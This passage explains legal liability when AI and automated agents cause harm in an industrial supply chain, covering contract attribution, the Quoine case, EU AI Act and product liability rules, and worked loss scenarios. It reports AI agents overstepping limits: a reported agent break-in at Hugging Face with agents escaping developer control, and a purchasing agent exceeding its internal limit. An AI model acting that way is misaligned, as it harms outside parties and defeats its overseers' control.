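People often settle who is responsible for harm by blaming whoever was closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who barely controlled an automated system can absorb the blame for it, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. The pilots made errors, but the automation had helped put them in that position. At C, the person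 most exposed to this kind of blame is the operator who pressed "start" on a job that an agent had chosen.

Many AI products combine services from several firms, and each firm can see only a few steps up or down the chain. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call this limit the accountability horizon in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). A knows that it uses E, but may not know which model E's agent runs on or which cloud hosts it. If that model changes overnight, A's investigators won't know whom to ask.

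### Whether the gap is one of principle

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because their makers can't predict what the machines will do and so nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. If he is right, better records would not help to assign blame.

The gap looks larger or smaller depending on how responsibility is defined. Under the definition that Mohsen and Naumov apply to the three polluting factories, nobody is responsible for some of the fish deaths when the factories choose their lakes in turn. If they choose at the same time, nobody is ever responsible, because no factory can save all the fish alone. Mohsen and Naumov treat making harm unavoidable as a different form of responsibility, which would apply to a factory that leaves the next one no safe lake.

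Courts don't need to settle this before they order someone to pay. A legislature can make a manufacturer liable without any fault, and a contract can make B pay for late castings whatever the reason. So a gap in payment is a choice that lawmakers or companies have made, or have failed to make. Most of the disputes in the brake-housing chain are of this kind:

- Nobody can explain the temperature request because E deleted its data. This is missing evidence.
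- A and B each have a good argument about the Thursday delivery because their contract never defined "delivery date". This is a missing term.
- The pump maker loses its foundry slot because five buyers' agents rushed to the same supplier. If the foundry was free to take a higher bid, nobody broke a duty, and perfect records would only confirm that.

Of the losses here, the pump maker's comes closest to showing a gap in legal principle. The law usually doesn't compensate such losses, because companies lose orders to higher bidders all the time. Agents may make these losses more frequent and sudden, which is an argument for new rules on scarce capacity, but it doesn't give the pump maker a claim today.

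### When an agent's deal binds its company

An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe anyone castings or money. The law has to attribute its messages to somebody. According to a draft guide from UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, AI raised doubts about such attribution because it can be hard to explain what an autonomous system did and to trace the result to the will of a particular party.

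The commission responded in July 2024 by adopting the UNCITRAL *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template that countries can enact. According to the UN Information Service (2024), the law covers AI, smart contracts and transactions between machines. It defines an automated system as one that can act without a person having to review or intervene. It covers systems whose behaviour is "deterministic or non-deterministic", so it treats a rule-based scheduler and a language model the same way.

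Article 7 lets the companies agree on how to attribute an agent's actions. Without an agreement, an action is attributed to the company that uses the system for that purpose. Under Article 8, unless the companies have agreed otherwise, company B can't rely on an action by company A's agent if A could not reasonably have expected it and B knew, or should have known, that A did not expect it.

The order for 400 housings would bind A under these rules, because it was larger than usual but plausible, and B had no reason to doubt it. But B's staff would probably have to ask before starting work on an order for 40,000 housings, which is more than seven years' supply at 20 cars a day.

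A model law has no force until a country adopts it, but similar rules have applied in the United States for about 25 years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from rejecting a contract just because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

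These rules give little protection to a company whose agent exceeded an internal limit. In the server purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, a court would probably protect the seller, who relied on the authority the buyer appeared to have given its agent. A company that wants its limit to bind its partners has to tell them about it, or write into the contract that no order above a certain value is final until a named person confirms it.

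*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard clauses for such points, prepared for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The institute had not approved the draft of 28 May 2026.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes between two programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, a cryptocurrency trading dispute decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran an exchange and was also the main trader supplying it with offers. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed those offers. The program lost its connection to outside prices.

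B2C2, a trading firm, also used software to sell on the exchange. The software normally set its price from other traders' offers. A director had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that the software would never stop if there were too few offers. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Six days after the password change, the exchange's software automatically closed the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether, at the best price available and without contacting them first. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for more than 3,092 bitcoin, though the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin on the open market. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

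Quoine argued that the sales were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price, and that B2C2 should have known it. No person had been thinking about the price when the trades took place, so the majority looked at the programmer. According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), the judges asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer had tried to take advantage of such a mistake. The director had set the fallback price to keep the software running, so the contracts stood. The terms of use also gave Quoine no right to cancel, and described a filled order as irreversible. B2C2 won on breach of contract but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust.

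One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and any trader would have recognised a price 250 times too high as an error. This test is closer to Article 8 of the UN model law.

The majority's reasoning fits language-model agents badly. The majority relied on B2C2's software being deterministic. The same input always gave the same output, so the court could learn something about every trade from what the programmer knew. Nobody at B writes a price into a language model, so B's engineers could truthfully say that they never had any particular offer in mind.

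WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that the court considered the programmer's knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was formed. So if B's monitor flags an absurd order from A and the engineer responsible says nothing, A could argue that B knew the order was a mistake. This gives B some reason not to monitor too closely, though a court can also hold B to what it should have known.

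### European rules in December 2026

The European Union is replacing or extending several laws at once, so the rules that apply to an accident depend on its date and on when the companies bought their machines and software:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act's transparency duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
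| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products marketed after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as managing workers |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products, and AI requirements for machinery |

The AI Act is the only one of these laws with general rules on human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer, meaning the company that uses the system, has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer also has to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if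 it appears dangerous. Employers have to tell workers before introducing such a system.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to the dates in the table, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A maker that sells the first unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards. Factories may therefore use exempt systems for many years.

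The same regulation also moved machinery off the list of products to which the AI Act's full high-risk rules would apply. Machinery is now on a second list, and the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These include human oversight by design, quality management, logs and incident reports, but not the requirements of Article 26. A robot maker will have to build in the means of oversight, but the machinery rules won't include the AI Act's duty to staff that oversight with competent people. C will still have duties under general workplace safety law.

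### Which industrial agents fall outside

Most agents in the brake-housing chain fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The Act covers AI systems for ordering, routing and scheduling, but they are rarely high-risk. Systems that only follow fixed rules written by people generally don't count as AI under the Act, so it doesn't cover B's rule-based scheduler, even if the scheduler causes the same harm as a language model would.

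| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A's ordering agent, D's route planner, E's slot proposals | Normally not high-risk |
| Software at B that assigns shifts by workers' past behaviour | High-risk, duties from 2 December 2027 |
| A learned system that stops C's robot when a person comes near | High-risk, duties to come through the Machinery Regulation |
| An agent that can change B's furnace temperature | Unclear |

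The furnace agent is hard to classify under the amended Act's definition of a safety component. A component can qualify if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger. The introduction to the amendment excludes systems that only optimise performance, automate work or check quality unrelated to safety. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the change as a relief for companies that use AI to optimise operations, as long as a failure creates no safety risk. A faulty temperature request could create such a risk if B's separate protection also failed. E might reply that its service in a distant data centre isn't a component of B's furnace. Even if it were, the machinery category also depends on whether the product needs an outside safety assessment.

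Some lighter duties apply more widely. Since August 2026, AI that deals directly with people generally has to make clear that it is AI. This rule covers an AI agent that phones a carrier to negotiate a freight rate, but not one that exchanges messages with another AI agent.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers some of the agents that the AI Act does not. A tracker from the trade association AREA (2026) confirms that the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and a 2006 directive governs machines until then. It requires makers to protect machines against corruption through network connections. A self-learning control system must not move a machine beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Driverless vehicles like D's must have a function that lets a supervisor stop them remotely. EUROGIP's *Machinery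 Regulation 2023/1230* notes that these basic safety requirements apply in full even though the standards for AI in machinery don't exist yet.

A factory can also take on the maker's duties. If C connects an outside agent to its robot in a way that the maker had not planned, and the connection creates a danger that requires new protective equipment, C has substantially modified the machine, and the regulation treats C as the manufacturer.

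### Product liability and cybersecurity duties

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, sets out who pays when a defective product injures someone. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, so E could be a manufacturer. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, only a defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can consider whether the product keeps learning and how it interacts with other products.

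Under the directive, once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant records. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract. If several are liable, the victim can collect the full sum from any one of them.

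Only individuals have these rights. The directive doesn't cover lost profit or property used exclusively for business, so A can't use it to claim for an idle production line. In 2025, the Commission also dropped a separate AI liability proposal, and national law still governs negligence claims.

Cybersecurity law imposes duties on companies but does not directly compensate anyone for harm. Under the NIS2 directive, medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers. They must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Managers must approve the security measures and can be held liable for breaches. The listed sectors include car manufacturing and cloud services, so A and E are covered. They do not include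 metal casting or ordinary road haulage, so B and D may be exempt, even though a failure at either can stop A. According to White & Case, negotiations on changes to NIS2 were still under way after the AI Act amendment took effect.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of connected products, such as the controller in B's furnace. They already have to report actively exploited weaknesses within 24 hours, and from December 2027 they will have to meet security requirements and supply updates. A breach of either law can help a company show that its partner was careless, but the company still needs a separate legal ground to claim money.

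### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal law on human oversight of industrial AI. State courts decide most injury cases, and they disagree about when software counts as a product. Workers' compensation pays for accidents at work regardless of fault. In return, employees usually can't sue their employer, though they can sue the maker of the machine.

Companies that lose only money have a harder time recovering it. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and a company that had hired the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The Supreme Court rejected the company's claim because the company did not own the ship. If E's agent damaged B's furnace and A's line stopped as a result, A would face the same objection, so it would need a contract with E to recover its losses.

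A pending case may clarify what a developer owes outsiders when its agents do damage. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and says that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants the company to change its practices and give up profits. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Because the plaintiff is the state, even a complete victory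 might not settle what Hugging Face itself could claim.

Under Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law of 2018, a contract that an automated system makes or performs binds the party that uses the system. China's Civil Code lets an injured person claim from either the maker or the seller of a defective product, but doesn't mention software. It also voids contract terms that exclude liability for personal injury, or for property losses caused deliberately or by gross negligence. An injured worker can claim under civil law as well as from work injury insurance, so a Chinese employer is more exposed to liability than most American employers.

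### A worker injured at C

Suppose E moves a batch of castings forward, and C's agent switches a robot arm from plastic covers to brake housings. Nobody has assessed the arm for sharp, heavy parts. The gripper drops a casting and injures a worker.

If C is in Germany, the statutory accident insurer pays for treatment, rehabilitation and, if necessary, a pension. The worker has to show only that the accident happened at work. The insurer doesn't pay for pain and suffering, and the worker can't normally sue C unless C acted intentionally. For anything more, the worker has to look to other companies:

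| Possible defendant | What the worker would argue | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's maker | The arm should have refused an unassessed part | Manual, safety software version, record of the stop | C may have changed how the robot worked |
| Supplier of C's agent | The software could choose a job that nobody had approved | List of permitted jobs, the agent's log | C may have set the permissions wrongly |
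| E | The new slot led to the change of job | Slot request and its reasons | E proposed a time, not a way to grip castings |
| A | A's order set everything off | Order and delivery date | A had no control over the robot |

The claims against the robot's maker and the agent's supplier are the most promising, but they could fall under different laws. If C bought the robot in 2022 and the agent in 2027, the product liability rules of 1985 apply to the robot and the new rules apply to the agent. Only the new rules give the worker a right to disclosure, and only from defendants, so the worker might have to sue the agent's supplier to see its logs.

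Evidence may be deleted before the worker brings a claim. The Machinery Regulation requires certain safety systems to record data about their decisions, mainly so that authorities can check whether the machine complies. That data must be kept for only a year, while the worker has three years to bring a product liability claim. A lawyer should therefore ask C and the robot's maker within weeks to preserve their records. E's data may already be gone by then if E keeps it for only 30 days.

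C's changes could leave the worker with less compensation. If C connected the agent to the robot without the maker's approval, the maker can argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. C may then count as the manufacturer, but as the employer it is still protected from the worker's claim. If the agent's supplier can also show that its software worked as described, the worker receives only the accident insurer's payments, which do not cover pain and suffering. The insurer can try to recover its costs from C if C was grossly negligent.

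C's operator could still face an internal inquiry for pressing "start". If the investigators considered only who pressed the button, they would repeat the pattern Elish describes. They should also establish who allowed the agent to choose unassessed jobs, and whether the operator had the time and information to object.

### A week's lost production at A

Now suppose that B stops delivering for so long that A's line is down for five working days. A builds 100 fewer cars and loses €600,000, assuming €6,000 of profit and fixed costs per car. Nobody is hurt, so the claim depends almost entirely on contracts and insurance.

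Without special terms, A would have a reasonable claim against B. The UN convention on international sales of goods applies by default to many sales between companies in countries such as Germany, the United States and China. It includes lost profit in damages, up to the loss the seller could have foreseen when the companies made the contract. B knows that a carmaker can't build cars without brake housings. To support its claim, A needs the order, B's confirmation, the delivery record and accounts showing that the missing housings stopped the line.

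Few suppliers accept that risk for a cheap part. Suppose the order was for 400 housings at €60 each, or €24,000, and the contract caps damages for late delivery at 5%, or €1,200. E's terms limit its liability to a year's fees, here €40,000. A also has insurance against interruptions at suppliers. The policy starts to pay after two lost working days and requires physical damage at the supplier. What A recovers then depends on why B stopped:

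| | B's furnace burns out | A fault in E's software wipes out B's slots |
|---|---|---|
| From B | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| From E | nothing | €40,000 |
| From A's insurer | €360,000 | nothing |
| Left with A | €238,800 | €558,800 |

The stoppage is the same in both cases, but A bears more than twice as much of the loss when the cause is software. A's share could be even larger, because many service terms exclude lost profit altogether, and B might be excused if the contract treats an outage at E as an event beyond B's control.

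A could challenge the caps in court. German courts often refuse to enforce standard terms that excuse gross negligence or undermine a contract's central promise, even between companies. American courts usually uphold limits that two businesses have agreed on. In either country, A would need to prove what went wrong inside E, and E holds most of the evidence. A right to inspect logs after a serious failure may therefore be worth more to A than a slightly higher cap.

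The caps also weaken the incentive to prevent faults. If E's software has a 10% chance of such a fault each year, A's expected loss is €60,000 a year and E's expected liability to A is €4,000. A safeguard that costs €20,000 a year and prevents the fault would save the two companies money overall, but E would lose money if it paid for the safeguard alone. A could offer to share the cost, or pay a higher fee in return for a higher cap.

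A separate cyber policy might cover an outage at E, usually after a waiting period and up to a lower limit. Such policies often exclude state-backed attacks and failures of public power or telephone networks. Insurers are also restricting cover for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover.

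These policies are a poor fit for losses caused by an agent that works as designed but makes a bad decision. When A's agent ordered 400 housings based on a false sales figure, there was no fire, system failure or break-in. A would have to pay for the housings itself unless its contract with B let it cancel before the mould change.
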